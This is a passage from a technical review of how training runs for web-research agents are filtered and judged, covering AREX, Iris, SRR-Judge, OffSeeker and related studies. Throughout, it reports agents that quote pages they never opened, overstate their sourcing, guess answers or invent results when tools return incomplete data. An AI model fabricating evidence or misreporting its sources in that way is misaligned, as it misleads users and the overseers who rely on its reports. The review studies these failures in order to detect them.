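In *WebWatcher*, Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025) use a simpler check for an agent that handles images as well as text. After matching the final answer, they have GPT-4o review each tool call with its result. They discard runs with hallucinated content, contradictions or unjustified calls, and then runs with fewer than three tool calls. Their stated purpose is to stop lucky guesses from passing as meaningful tool use. But GPT-4o also wrote the runs, so it may approve reasoning because it resembles its own.

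### Quoting a page the run never opened

In another invented run on the Hamar question, the teacher's first search returns titles with short excerpts. The excerpt from a local history yearbook mentions a seed exchange without naming a town. The teacher doesn't open the yearbook, but its next thought is, "The yearbook states that the exchange moved into the old station at Hamar." The teacher then searches twice for the station at Hamar, gets general pages about the town's railways, and answers Hamar, citing the yearbook.

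This run passes the outcome filter. It also passes a rule that the answer must appear somewhere in the tool results, because the teacher put "Hamar" in its queries and the search engine returned pages containing it. FORT-Searcher's measure flags the run because the teacher wrote the answer before any tool returned it. GPT-4o's review in WebWatcher might miss the problem, because each search is reasonable and returns a relevant result, while the invention is in the thought between them. OffSeeker's third fault describes this invention exactly. AREX's second and third stages should both remove the run if the judge compares the quotation with the excerpt.

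A milder, real case appears in the example run that Zhou and colleagues print. The question, from the GAIA benchmark, asks how many cups of honey someone must remove from a gallon before it weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise, using densities from a particular LibreTexts chemistry course. The agent opened one page, a chemistry textbook on another site, and noted that it "appears to be" from the right source. One turn later it wrote that it had found the densities in the specified LibreTexts materials, although it had never opened a LibreTexts page.

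The answer, six cups, is right, but it would be right for any honey density between 1.38 and 1.45 grams per cubic centimetre, the whole range given in one of the agent's first search results. We therefore can tell almost nothing from the final answer about where the agent got the density it used.

This run also shows an ambiguity in AREX's third stage. The opened page contains both densities, so the run stays if the evidence only has to be enough to reconstruct the answer, but it is removed if unsupported claims are disqualifying, because its claim about the source is unsupported. Removing it seems better for training, because a student that copies the run learns to overstate its sourcing.

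### How often runs invent evidence

The main evidence from browsing is measured per claim, not per run. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) split the records of six research systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, into single claims, then checked each claim against the pages it cited and against everything the system had retrieved. Between 9.8% and 15.1% of claims had no support anywhere in the record. Another 7.5% to 21.4% had support, but not from the page cited.

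These rates are probably higher than normal. Three quarters of the 100 tasks were those on which two test agents had hallucinated most, and the rest were questions the team had altered to have no answer. Commercial systems also show only part of their work, so some of the "unsupported" claims may be based on pages missing from the record.

For five of the systems, the team also measured how many planned actions built on an earlier hallucinated claim, and found that only 0.2% to 1.8% did. If that holds for shorter tasks, most hallucinated claims don't divert the search, which would help explain how a run can contain one and still reach the right answer.

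When a search fails, agents sometimes decline to answer instead of inventing something. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a web-search agent failed 63 BrowseComp-Plus questions, declining to answer 33 of them.

Some studies outside browsing do count whole runs. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests agents that look for faults in databases. In one task, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an upstream table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspects the exchange-rate and payment tables and traces the error. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a log, but still names the exchange-rate table. A right answer counts as unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted evidence. Across seven commercial models, 14.8% to 23.1% of right answers were unsupported, with an average of 18%. These could include answers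 reached by a valid alternative route.

All 75 unsupported right answers came from tasks with an explicit error message, which can reveal the faulty column. The 105 right answers on tasks where a figure was wrong but no error message appeared all had enough support. Such a message is like a searchable name left in a research question, and the result supports FORT-Searcher's approach of fixing the question.

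*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports a similar share for two language models with tools. In 64 constructed cases that required evidence, 54 answers were right, and 11 of those (20%) had no support. The cases were paired so that the same guess was right in one and wrong in the other, which made about half of all guesses succeed.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents working with files, databases and a simulated web server. Depending on the agent, 5.5% to 25.9% of the 2,100 runs ended with the agent confidently inventing an answer. Most of these answers were wrong, so an outcome filter would remove those runs. The study is more useful for showing what triggers invention. When the tool denied access outright, agents usually admitted failure and invented an answer in 15.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible but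 incomplete result, they invented one in 38.3% of runs.

OffSeeker's first check drops every run with an error message or an empty result, but it can miss incomplete data, which agents tend to handle less honestly than visible failures. The check also removes runs in which the teacher recovered well from an error, so the student sees few examples of how to do that.

None of these studies measures the share of correct browsing runs that rest on invented evidence. OffSeeker's fifth check could come close, because it applies only to runs that have already passed the answer check. The share it rejected would show how often the judge considered the process faulty despite a correct answer, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it.

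### What a judge of the final answer misses

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a judge that reads only the final answer can seem to detect faults it cannot see if it is tested only on faulty runs. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk, not web research, and planted one fault in each, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four fault types, depending on the fault. It flagged the clean originals at exactly the same rate, so it was not detecting the faults.

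When the same judge model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it caught 69%, so the instructions mattered as well as the extra information.

The step-checking judge was much worse at spotting invented claims in the reply. It caught only 9 of 50 false promises, such as a cancelled subscription that the record never mentioned. Eight of those nine used the same wording, an apology with a voucher. In one case it missed, the judge approved all six steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. A filter for research runs therefore needs two separate instructions, one to check the steps and one to compare the final claims with the evidence. AREX's second and third stages roughly match that division.

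Planted faults are also easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk itself, and a rule-based checker found that 13 of the 60 runs failed. The step-checking judge flagged six of those 13.

### How often the evidence judge is wrong

Language models are far from reliable judges of long agent runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, collected 693 runs by agents doing research, mathematics, science and other tool-based tasks, and asked 13 models which runs contained a hallucination. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, while always answering yes would have been right 64% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at finding the faulty step, and it named the right one 41.1% of the time. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more, and research runs often have dozens of steps.

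These numbers are hard to apply to a filter. Liu and colleagues define a hallucinated run as one with a wrong final answer, and an outcome filter already removes those runs. They also excluded every run on which four strong models agreed, so the benchmark lacks the easy cases. The judges date from 2025, and current models are probably better.

Suppose such a judge filters 500 correct runs, of which 90 are unsupported, matching the 18% that Kwok and colleagues found for databases. If it catches 70% of the unsupported runs and wrongly rejects 30% of the sound ones, 27 unsupported and 287 sound runs remain. The unsupported share falls from 18% to 8.6%, but 123 sound runs are lost. Those would probably come disproportionately from long searches, which contain more for a judge to misread.

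Checking claims one at a time gives better accuracy on each claim, but the errors add up over a run. Zhan and colleagues' claim checker was right on 95.2% of general factual claims (FEVER) and 87.3% of scientific claims (SciFact-Open). If a sound run makes 100 claims and the checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the run has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing with no flags. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 37% of such runs would pass. AREX's rule against runs that "contain unsupported claims" would therefore discard most sound runs if the team enforced it literally with a checker like this. Checking only the ten or so claims that lead to the answer would let 60% through at the 5% rate.

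Asking a model directly whether an answer is fabricated can also fail badly. In an early version of their system, Kaynar and colleagues had a language model veto final answers that it considered fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones. They replaced most of this check with code that looks for an answer's main values in the tool results and recomputes simple totals. A language model then checks only whether the agent answered the question it was asked. With a second model that also supervised the agent's steps, this system cut the share of runs with inventions from 17.3% to 10.8%.

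### What a grounding check cannot see

Kaynar and colleagues' system was least effective on incomplete tool results, where agents invented most often. It reduced inventions there only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone brought no improvement. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the file tool had returned only half the rows. The agent had summed those rows correctly, so comparing its total with the tool results did not reveal the error. A partly loaded web page could cause the same error.

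Many research agents never see the original web page. In WebDancer and OffSeeker, the page-visit tool returns a summary written by a second model. If that model misreads the page, the agent can quote the summary accurately, and a judge that reads only the record will mark the claim as supported. Catching the error would require fetching the original page again, which is resource-intensive across tens of thousands of runs and impossible if the page has changed.

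An agent can also take a wrong fact from an accurate page that it reads directly. On one test in *From Crawled to Published*, the agent tended to find the right entity but extract the wrong figure. That figure may well appear on the page describing something else, so a text search would count it as supported. The outcome filter catches the mistake if the figure is the final answer, but the run can still end correctly if it is an intermediate fact, as in the honey question.

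A grounding check also doesn't establish that a source is true. Comparing the answer with the reference normally helps catch false sources, since a false page should lead to a wrong answer. But both AREX and OffSeeker generate their questions and reference answers from web pages. If the teacher finds the same false page that produced the question, its answer matches the reference and the page supports that answer, so the run passes both tests.

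Finally, an answer's presence in the record is weak evidence that the record supports it. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) examined wrong BrowseComp answers by a team of GPT-5 agents in cases where the right answer had also appeared in the record. In all 40 sampled cases, the wrong answer appeared at least three times. A rule that only checks whether an answer appears in the record would have approved both. The judge has to check each answer against each clue, which is slower and requires the kind of reading where judges make the most mistakes.

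### Whether students learn to look for evidence

Kwok and colleagues ran the most direct training experiment, using database agents. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on the correct evidence paths for a set of faults. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 29.2% to 17.1%, and the share of its correct answers that were unsupported rose from 16.3% to 52.1%. The average share of the evidence that it inspected fell from 82% to 7%, which suggests that training broke its ability to investigate. The experiment is therefore a poor proxy for AREX, whose students imitate complete runs by a working teacher. But it does show that good evidence in the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will look for evidence itself.

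Reinforcement learning with a reward for inspecting the evidence worked better. Accuracy rose to 36.7% and the unsupported share fell to 5.4%. In a related experiment with a stronger 27-billion-parameter model, however, the unsupported share fell only from 13.3% to 13.0%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Repairing unsupported runs may use fewer resources than discarding them. *Why Didn't It Check?* used a controller that detected unsupported answers and requested the missing evidence. This corrected all ten wrong answers and supplied the missing support for the eleven that were right by luck, using 21 extra tool calls. A teacher could repair its runs this way before they enter the training set, which would keep hard questions that a strict filter loses. But the repaired runs would still show a guess followed by a check, so the student would learn to guess first.

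## Iris: judging single turns as well as final answers

When AREX's filter finds a serious flaw, it removes the whole run, including the good steps. *Iris*, which the AllSpark Team published in September 2026, also starts by discarding whole runs. A judge then reads the surviving runs turn by turn, where a turn is one stretch of reasoning plus the tool call or answer that follows it. The training step ignores the turns the judge marks as bad. The team trained two agents this way, Iris-mini with 35 billion parameters and Iris-pro with 397 billion.

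### Removing whole runs

The team generates questions from linked web pages and replaces every name except the answer with a description. A reference model then tries each question without tools, once from memory and once with the relevant facts supplied. The team keeps the question only if the model fails from memory and succeeds with the facts. This filter reduces how often the teacher can answer from memory, although a teacher that knows more than the reference model could still recall some answers. It is less effective at catching ambiguous questions, because the supplied facts point to the intended answer and the filter would miss a valid alternative elsewhere on the web.

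Iris's training mix also includes public question sets, among them OpenSeeker. Deng and colleagues found that in 20% of correct runs on OpenSeeker, the model named the answer before any tool returned it. The Iris team describes the memory check only for its own questions.

A strong teacher, which the team doesn't name, attempts the questions on the live web. Its runs must then pass four checks:

- The run finishes, and an LLM judge accepts its answer.
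- The text contains no repetition loops.
- The run has at least a minimum number of turns with tool calls. The team doesn't publish the number.
- The run is not an exact copy of another.

The repetition check uses file compression. For a window of text w, it computes

ρ(w) = length of w / length of w after compression

The compressor, zlib, replaces a repeated stretch of text with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. Ordinary English shrinks to between a third and a half of its length, while one sentence repeated fifty times shrinks to a few percent. The filter slides the window along the run and discards the run if ρ reaches a threshold anywhere. WebDancer's rule counted repeated sequences of ten tokens, while this filter catches loops of almost any length. Further detectors look for patterns such as consecutive tool calls with identical arguments. None of them is likely to catch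 an agent that asks the same question ten different ways.

### A rubric drawn from the runs

A run that reaches the correct answer can still contain a pointless search, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or reasoning that doesn't match the action after it. Judging single turns is difficult because a search that looks wasteful by itself may be reasonable exploration. The team therefore asked the judge to criticise a sample of runs freely and turned the recurring faults, such as misreading the question, into a rubric, rather than writing the criteria by hand.

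For each turn, the judge then sees the question, the reference answer and a fixed number of neighbouring turns, and decides whether to keep or mask the turn. The team masks at most 10% of the teacher's turns in any run, so that an overzealous judge can't remove too much. The loss is

L = − average over runs of Σ mₜ log p(uₜ | everything before turn t)

Here uₜ is what the teacher wrote in turn t, and mₜ is 1 for a kept turn and 0 for a masked one. The sum includes the final answer. If every mₜ is 1, this is ordinary SFT on the runs that passed the filter. Setting one mₜ to 0 removes that turn's term from the sum, but the turn remains part of "everything before" for all later turns. The student is therefore trained to continue from the bad turn as the teacher did, without being trained to write the bad turn itself.

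JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* explains why it masks mistakes in coding agents' runs. Cutting a run at its first mistake loses everything after it, and deleting the mistake creates a record of a run that never happened. With masking, the student can also learn how the teacher recovered.

Masking a turn works for a mistake the teacher later corrects, but less well for one that later turns rely on. In the Hamar run, the judge might mask the turn where the teacher invents the quotation. But the next turn uses that quotation to answer Hamar, so the student still learns to trust a quotation that the page doesn't contain. The cap also means that a run with fewer than ten turns can't have any turn masked, unless the team rounds up.

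In long runs, the fixed window keeps the judge from detecting that a search repeats one from thirty turns earlier, or from checking whether a page opened near the start supports the final answer. The mask therefore can't replace an evidence check like AREX's.

### Climbing without published steps

After imitation, the team trains the agent with reinforcement learning on the live web. The reward is 1 if a judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The team then trains the agent to imitate its own runs and repeats the cycle, which it calls a *climb*. For each question the agent solved in at most half of its attempts, the team keeps the shortest correct run that has at least a minimum number of tool-calling turns.

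Iris alternates between GRPO and SFT because GRPO uses a rare success only relative to the rest of its group, while SFT trains the agent to copy it directly. As the agent improves, the selected questions get harder, and the team can stop when few are left.

The minimum is meant to remove lucky guesses, and the preference for short runs discourages needless searching. Together they favour the runs closest to the minimum, so a guess made just after it would be chosen over a sound search that took twice as long. The rule also picks only questions that the agent usually fails, where guesses can make up a large share of the successes.

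The team publishes no scores for individual cycles, so outsiders can't tell how much each climb added. It also doesn't report an ablation of the mask, the rubric or the repetition check. Retraining with every mₜ set to 1 would test the mask directly.

Only the final scores are available. Iris-mini answered 82.2% of BrowseComp questions and Iris-pro 88.6%. FORT-Searcher's 35-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% after imitation alone, on runs that had passed only an answer check, so Iris-mini's score doesn't show that judging single turns helped. The comparison is loose because both scores depend partly on context management, which raised Iris-mini's score from 64.7% to 82.2%.

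### SRR-Judge: correcting a step before the search runs

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SRR-Judge*, use a judge while the run is still in progress. Their judge is a 32-billion-parameter model that rates each step from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- The reasoning is clear and concise.
- The step follows from earlier ones and moves the question forward.
- The search query suits its purpose or, at the last step, the answer is faithful to what the run retrieved.
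- The step covers the important parts of the question and leaves little room for improvement.

To produce training data, the agent proposes five versions of every step, and the run continues with the one rated highest. If none scores above 4, the judge rewrites the best version and the agent carries out the rewritten step.

One BrowseComp question asks for an artist who was briefly married to a colloquial poet with an engineering degree. DeepSeek-R1 first listed famous people, including Allen Ginsberg and John Lennon, then searched for poets born between 1938 and 1941. The judge gave this step a 3 and rewrote the query to include the colloquial style and the engineering degree. The rewritten search ran after the reason for it was written, whereas WebSailor's rewriting model had already seen the search result when it wrote the reason.

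The judge learned from ratings by DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated each step five times, with the majority rating used. Zhang and colleagues then filtered out runs whose average rating conflicted with the correctness of the final answer. This probably improved the labels, but it also tends to remove runs that reached a right answer through poor steps and runs that searched well but failed. A process filter should treat these runs differently from an outcome filter, but the judge had fewer chances to learn from them.

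In the training experiment, QwQ-32B first learned to imitate 5,039 correct runs by DeepSeek-V3.1. It then attempted about 6,000 questions with the judge's help, and its correct runs were added to the training data, 3,581 in the first round and 2,650 in the second. For comparison, another copy of the model learned from its own runs chosen only by final answer.

| QwQ-32B after | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | Xbench-DeepSearch |
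|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher | 12.6% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| One round on its own runs, outcome filter only | 13.9% | 32.8% | 56.5% |
| One round on its own runs, with the judge | 15.1% | 36.5% | 59.7% |
| Two rounds with the judge | 16.2% | 38.3% | 61.3% |

After one round, the student trained with the judge scored 1.2 to 3.7 points higher than the student trained with the outcome filter alone. Scores with the judge varied by 1.5 to 2.7 points between repeated tests, so no single gap is convincing, but all three favor the judge. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because both students learned only from correct runs and the judge helped produce better runs rather than selecting among finished ones. The experiment also had no second round with the outcome filter alone, so part of the final gain may come from another round of training.

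The judge made a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, worse. When the judge corrected the model during searches, the model's BrowseComp score fell from 20.7% to 17.0% and its score on the Chinese version fell from 50.5% to 44.5%. This matters for filtering a teacher's runs because teachers are usually strong models. Iris's 10% cap at least limits the damage a weak judge could do.

### The correct run that keeps searching

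Another invented Hamar run is grounded and correct but wasteful. On its fourth tool call, the teacher opens the local history page that places the seed exchange in the old station at Hamar. It then makes sixteen more calls before answering Hamar, rechecking the botanist's biography, searching for the exchange in several wordings and reading about other stations.

An outcome filter keeps this run. A minimum length favours it, and AREX's evidence check gives no grounds for rejecting its answer. Iris's judge could mark the sixteen extra searches as redundant, but the cap allows it to mask only two of them because the run has 21 turns. Long tails like this are realistic, since Liu and Zhu found them in GPT-OSS-120B's runs.

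A student that copies the habit wastes searches and can run out of context. It may also abandon a right answer, as OpenResearcher's student did on the song-contest question. The filter removes the teacher's runs that end in either failure, but keeps those that still reach the right answer after the extra searching.

Minbyul describes an experiment designed around this flaw in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Correct*, a model card (the page that documents a released model) on the sharing site Hugging Face. Minbyul fine-tuned the same 35-billion-parameter model on four versions of one collection of browsing runs, with identical training settings. Minbyul's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Drop* and *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Repair* document two of the others.

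| Version | What happens to the runs | The wasteful Hamar run |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All stay as they are | Stays whole |
| Flawed runs dropped | Runs with harmful kinds of over-searching or ungrounded reasoning go | Goes |
| Flawed runs repaired | Searches made after the evidence was sufficient go, and so do whole ungrounded runs | Ends after the fourth call |
| Correct runs only | Runs whose answer doesn't match the reference go | Stays whole |

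The cards give no scores for any of the four students. Even with scores, the comparison would be hard to interpret because, as Minbyul points out, dropping runs and keeping only correct ones both shrink the training set.

The only reported result is from a later stage. According to FriendliAI, which hosts the models, Minbyul used reinforcement learning to teach two of the students when to stop. Training put the student at points in a run where it had to choose between answering and searching further, had it continue from each point eight times, and used fixed rules to reward appropriate stopping. For the student that had learned from unfiltered runs, about 32 training steps significantly reduced searching after it had the answer, without a detectable loss of accuracy. The student that had learned only from correct runs began to lose accuracy several times earlier, so Minbyul released the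 version from about step 14.

The cause is unknown. Correct runs tend to be shorter, so the outcome filter may have already removed some unnecessary searches, leaving this student with fewer to drop before the training began to remove useful checks. The smaller training set is another possible cause.

Repairing runs by cutting their tails may lead the student to check too little when more checking is needed, a risk the Repair card mentions. The outcome filter makes this worse, because it mostly keeps runs whose checks turned out to be unnecessary. In an invented example, a teacher soon finds a plausible candidate in each of 1,000 runs, and the candidate is right in 800. Further checks confirm those 800 and rule out the other 200, and the teacher then finds the right answer in 100 of them. The filter keeps 900 runs, and in 800 of them the checks didn't change the answer. Cutting those tails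 gives the student 800 examples of stopping at the first plausible candidate. A student that always did so would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the teacher.

The same problem affects any judge that is given the reference answer, including Iris's. A search that rules out a rival candidate looks redundant when the correct answer is already given.

Deleting turns from the middle of a run can do much more harm. In *WebClipper*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter model to remove the turns it classified as redundant from runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, and then retrained the agent on the shortened runs. Its average number of tool calls on BrowseComp fell from 63.7 to 37.1, but its score fell from 41.0% to 22.0%.

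Their own, more careful method uses a language model to turn each run into a graph that links every action to the information it produced, and that information to the later actions that used it. An algorithm finds the smallest set of actions that connects the question to the answer. They repeat this three times and delete the remaining actions only if at least two attempts agree. The same language model then rewrites the reasoning wherever a deletion left a gap. The agent trained on these runs scored 42.7% with 56.5 calls, searching 11% less without losing accuracy.

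Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, choose among whole runs instead of editing them, keeping the correct run for each question that uses the fewest tool calls and tokens. Imitating these runs changed the same agent less than one might expect. Its BrowseComp score rose to 42.8%, but it still made 61.3 calls per question, and on two of the three other tests it made more calls than before. A later stage of reinforcement learning brought the BrowseComp average down to 47.6 calls and raised the score to 44.7%. The reward in that stage multiplies correctness by scores for economy, and the score for tool calls is

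2eˢ / (eˢ + 1), where S = −(calls − fewest calls) / fewest calls

"Fewest calls" is the lowest number in any correct run on the same question. A run that makes twice as many calls as the shortest gets 0.54. But if one run guesses correctly after a single search, a sound run with ten calls gets about 0.0002, barely more than a wrong answer. Making few calls and gathering evidence are both qualities of the process, but a filter or reward that selects for one can work against the other.

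### Process filters against the outcome filter

Few experiments compare the two kinds of filter directly. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou and colleagues found that 10,000 runs chosen by search behaviour trained a student about as well as all 80,000. They didn't check the final answers in either set, so the result compares process filtering with no filtering. Their BrowseComp test was also too small to detect a modest difference. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 60 questions, where chance typically moves a score by about six points.

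The choice of score is also open to question. On BrowseComp, runs that investigated specific candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that often changed direction without investigating specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time. Runs that did both succeeded most often. But the score gives 80% of its weight to candidates and 20% to changes of direction. The filter can therefore favor runs that never change direction: a run that pursues one candidate in every query scores 0.80 without any changes of direction, while a run with 70% of its queries on candidates and four changes of direction in ten queries scores 0.64.

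The clearest direct comparison comes from agents that train other language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which a strong model chose data, trained a small model and tried to improve it. Their behaviour filter removes runs with recurring bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at failures, or never submitting a final model. Their outcome filter removes runs that didn't measurably improve the small model. They trained three copies of a 35-billion-parameter agent and tested each on twelve tasks, covering three small models and four skills. A score of 0 means no improvement on the small model, and 100 means matching its developers' fine-tuned version.

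| Filter | Overall | Tool use | School maths | Programming | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 46.23 | 47.50 | 28.90 | 0.00 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 32.62 | 39.88 | 27.89 | 4.12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 95.05 | 69.49 | 48.62 | 0.00 |

The untrained agent scored 5.80. The two single filters scored too close together to rank on twelve tasks, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated training. Combining the filters made a much larger difference, adding 22.6 points over the behaviour filter alone, though more than half of that gain comes from the three tool-use tasks. If each single-filter set included every run that passed that filter, the combined set was the smallest of the three but gave the best student. The extra runs would then have made the student worse, whereas OpenResearcher found that training on wrong answers worked as well.

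The difference may come from the kinds of fault involved. A wrong setting that stops a trained model from ending its answers is easy to recognise and directly ruins the result, while an unsupported inference in a browsing run is harder to spot and often does not visibly harm the result. For both kinds of agent, the outcome filter is biased against hard tasks. Runs on difficult mathematics rarely produced a measurable improvement, so Gao and colleagues' filter removed most of them, and their agent stayed weak at competition maths.

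Three studies of coding agents found modest gains from taking the process into account. JetBrains Research added failed runs, with their mistakes masked, to a set of correct ones, which raised the share of software issues solved from 30.9% to 32.2%, averaged over seven runs. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of more than two points from masking the steps that had triggered error messages. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained each student on 1,024 passing runs. Students scored 27.6% when trained on the runs with the most orderly process, 24.8% with random ones and 21.8% with the least orderly. Since every run in this study had passed, it comes closest to testing what a process filter adds to an outcome filter. But with one training run per set and 500 test tasks, chance could explain much of the 2.8-point gain over random selection.

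## OffSeeker and QUEST: what reinforcement learning adds to filtered imitation

A filter can only choose among runs that the teacher has already made. Reinforcement learning trains on the student's own runs, but it usually takes more compute, so it matters how much it adds. Agents differ in base model, data and tools, so comparing different agents doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Four projects have scores for the same model after it imitated filtered runs and again after reinforcement learning.

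| Agent | Second stage | BrowseComp | Chinese BrowseComp | Xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 (30 billion parameters) | Live reinforcement learning | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 61.7 → 73.7 | 66.0 → 74.1 |
| InfoAgent (14 billion) | Live reinforcement learning | 4.7 → 15.3 | 17.0 → 29.2 | 28.0 → 40.4 | – |
| DeepDive (9 billion) | Live reinforcement learning | 5.6 → 6.3 | 15.7 → 15.1 | 35.0 → 38.0 | – |
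| OffSeeker (8 billion) | Preference training on stored runs | 10.6 → 12.8 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 48.0 → 49.0 | 47.6 → 51.5 |

The WebSailor-V2 scores come from Li and colleagues, and the InfoAgent scores come from Zhang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues measured OffSeeker and compiled the figures for DeepDive, a 2025 agent whose public training set has 858 teacher runs.

WebSailor-V2 and InfoAgent each gained more than ten points on BrowseComp, far more than chance could explain. DeepDive gained 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,266 questions, which is within chance, and its score on the Chinese version fell slightly. DeepDive's low starting score doesn't explain its smaller gain, since InfoAgent started lower and gained fifteen times as much.

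### OffSeeker: learning from stored pairs

Zhou and colleagues designed OffSeeker (January 2026) to get the benefit of the second stage without live reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the 33,000 runs that had passed their five filters. They then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of runs on the same question, one better and one worse.

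To make the pairs, they had the student attempt each question several times, and a strong language model scored every attempt for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. They matched each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept a pair only if the better attempt had a strictly higher score. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

Write p(T) for the probability that the student gives to a run T, and p₀(T) for the probability given by a frozen copy of the student from the end of the imitation stage. The change that training has made to the run is

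Δ(T) = log p(T) − log p₀(T)

and the loss is

L = −average of log σ(β(Δ(better run) − Δ(worse run)))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly each pair affects training. Every Δ starts at zero, and each pair raises the probability of the better run and lowers that of the worse one. This effect weakens as the gap between the two runs widens, falling to about a tenth of its initial strength when β times the gap reaches 3.

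Like GRPO, and unlike filtered imitation of a teacher, DPO trains on the student's own runs and directly lowers the probability of bad ones. But GRPO collects new runs after every update, while DPO's pairs come from the student as it was before the stage began.

The scoring also lets DPO train on the four hypothetical Hamar runs, which are no use to GRPO because they all end in the right answer. Suppose the scoring model reads the steps and gives the sound search 9, the answer from memory 6, the lucky guess 4 and the invented quotation 3. OffSeeker's rule would pair each of the first two runs with each of the last two. The student would learn to prefer both searching and recalling to guessing, but not whether to search or recall, because those two runs never form a pair.

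DPO raised OffSeeker's scores on all six of its tests. It also helped in all four comparisons when Zhou and colleagues repeated the two stages with 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models on GAIA and the Chinese BrowseComp. This consistency suggests a real effect, but each gain is small; on GAIA it is four questions out of 103. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3% on GAIA and 30.0% on the Chinese BrowseComp with its full context, compared with 51.5% and 26.6% in the main results. If both tests used the same model, the variation between them is larger than DPO's gain.

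Training on more teacher runs could also have improved the student. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.7% on the Chinese BrowseComp when trained on 2,000 filtered runs and 24.2% when trained on the full set. That is a little over one point per doubling of the data, so DPO's 2.4 points are about what two more doublings would have added.

### What live training costs

Zhou and colleagues also tried GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter student to measure its cost. Fifty steps used about $350 of search calls, at $1 per thousand, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. If their batch of 128 counts questions, with eight attempts at each, the student made about seven searches per attempt. They stopped any attempt after ten minutes and marked it as failed, so slow websites could make a sound search count as a failure.

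Search is a small part of the total cost. Fifty steps at that speed take 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours, which would cost several times $350 even at a dollar an hour. The QwQ-32B agent in *Beyond Ten Turns* needed about 16,000 GPU-hours, and Zhou and colleagues put its search cost at a little over $360.

Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, compared with more than $2,918 for WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive. But the student had to search the web to produce the runs for the DPO pairs. With at most four pairs per question, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 questions and 21,000 runs. At the 15 searches per run that they assume for most other projects, the searches for these pairs would cost about $315, nearly as much as the GRPO trial.

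DPO saves searches mainly by reusing stored runs. Zhou and colleagues chose their training settings by grid search, which means trying many combinations, and live training would have needed new searches for each one.

### The base-model objection

The OffSeeker paper's title says online reinforcement learning is "not all you need". Its main evidence is that OffSeeker performs about as well as larger agents trained with it. For example, OffSeeker scored 26.6% on the Chinese BrowseComp, compared with 25.5% for WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter model. But WebSailor started from Qwen-2.5 and OffSeeker from the newer Qwen3, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

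The starting model can matter more than the second stage of training. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training recipe to two base models of similar size, Qwen3-30B and the newer Qwen3.5-35B. The newer model scored 45.5% on BrowseComp and 80.8% on GAIA, compared with 37.0% and 69.0% for the older one. The 8.5-point gap on BrowseComp is almost four times OffSeeker's gain from DPO.

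A fairer comparison is between InfoAgent and the 14-billion-parameter OffSeeker, which both come from the Qwen3 series. On the Chinese BrowseComp, InfoAgent went from 17.0% to 29.2% with live reinforcement learning, and OffSeeker went from 24.6% to 27.0% with DPO. The final scores are too close to tell apart on a test of about 300 questions. The models' search tools and context limits also differed, so the comparison offers only rough support for Zhou and colleagues. It suggests that live reinforcement learning adds most when imitation has left the student weak, and that better imitation can make up much of the difference.

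The support is weaker on the hardest questions. WebExplorer, an 8-billion-parameter agent with live training, beat OffSeeker on both versions of BrowseComp (14.6% against 12.8%, and 31.8% against 26.6%) but scored lower on GAIA. WebSailor-V2, with 30 billion parameters, scored far higher than both.

### QUEST: four versions of one model

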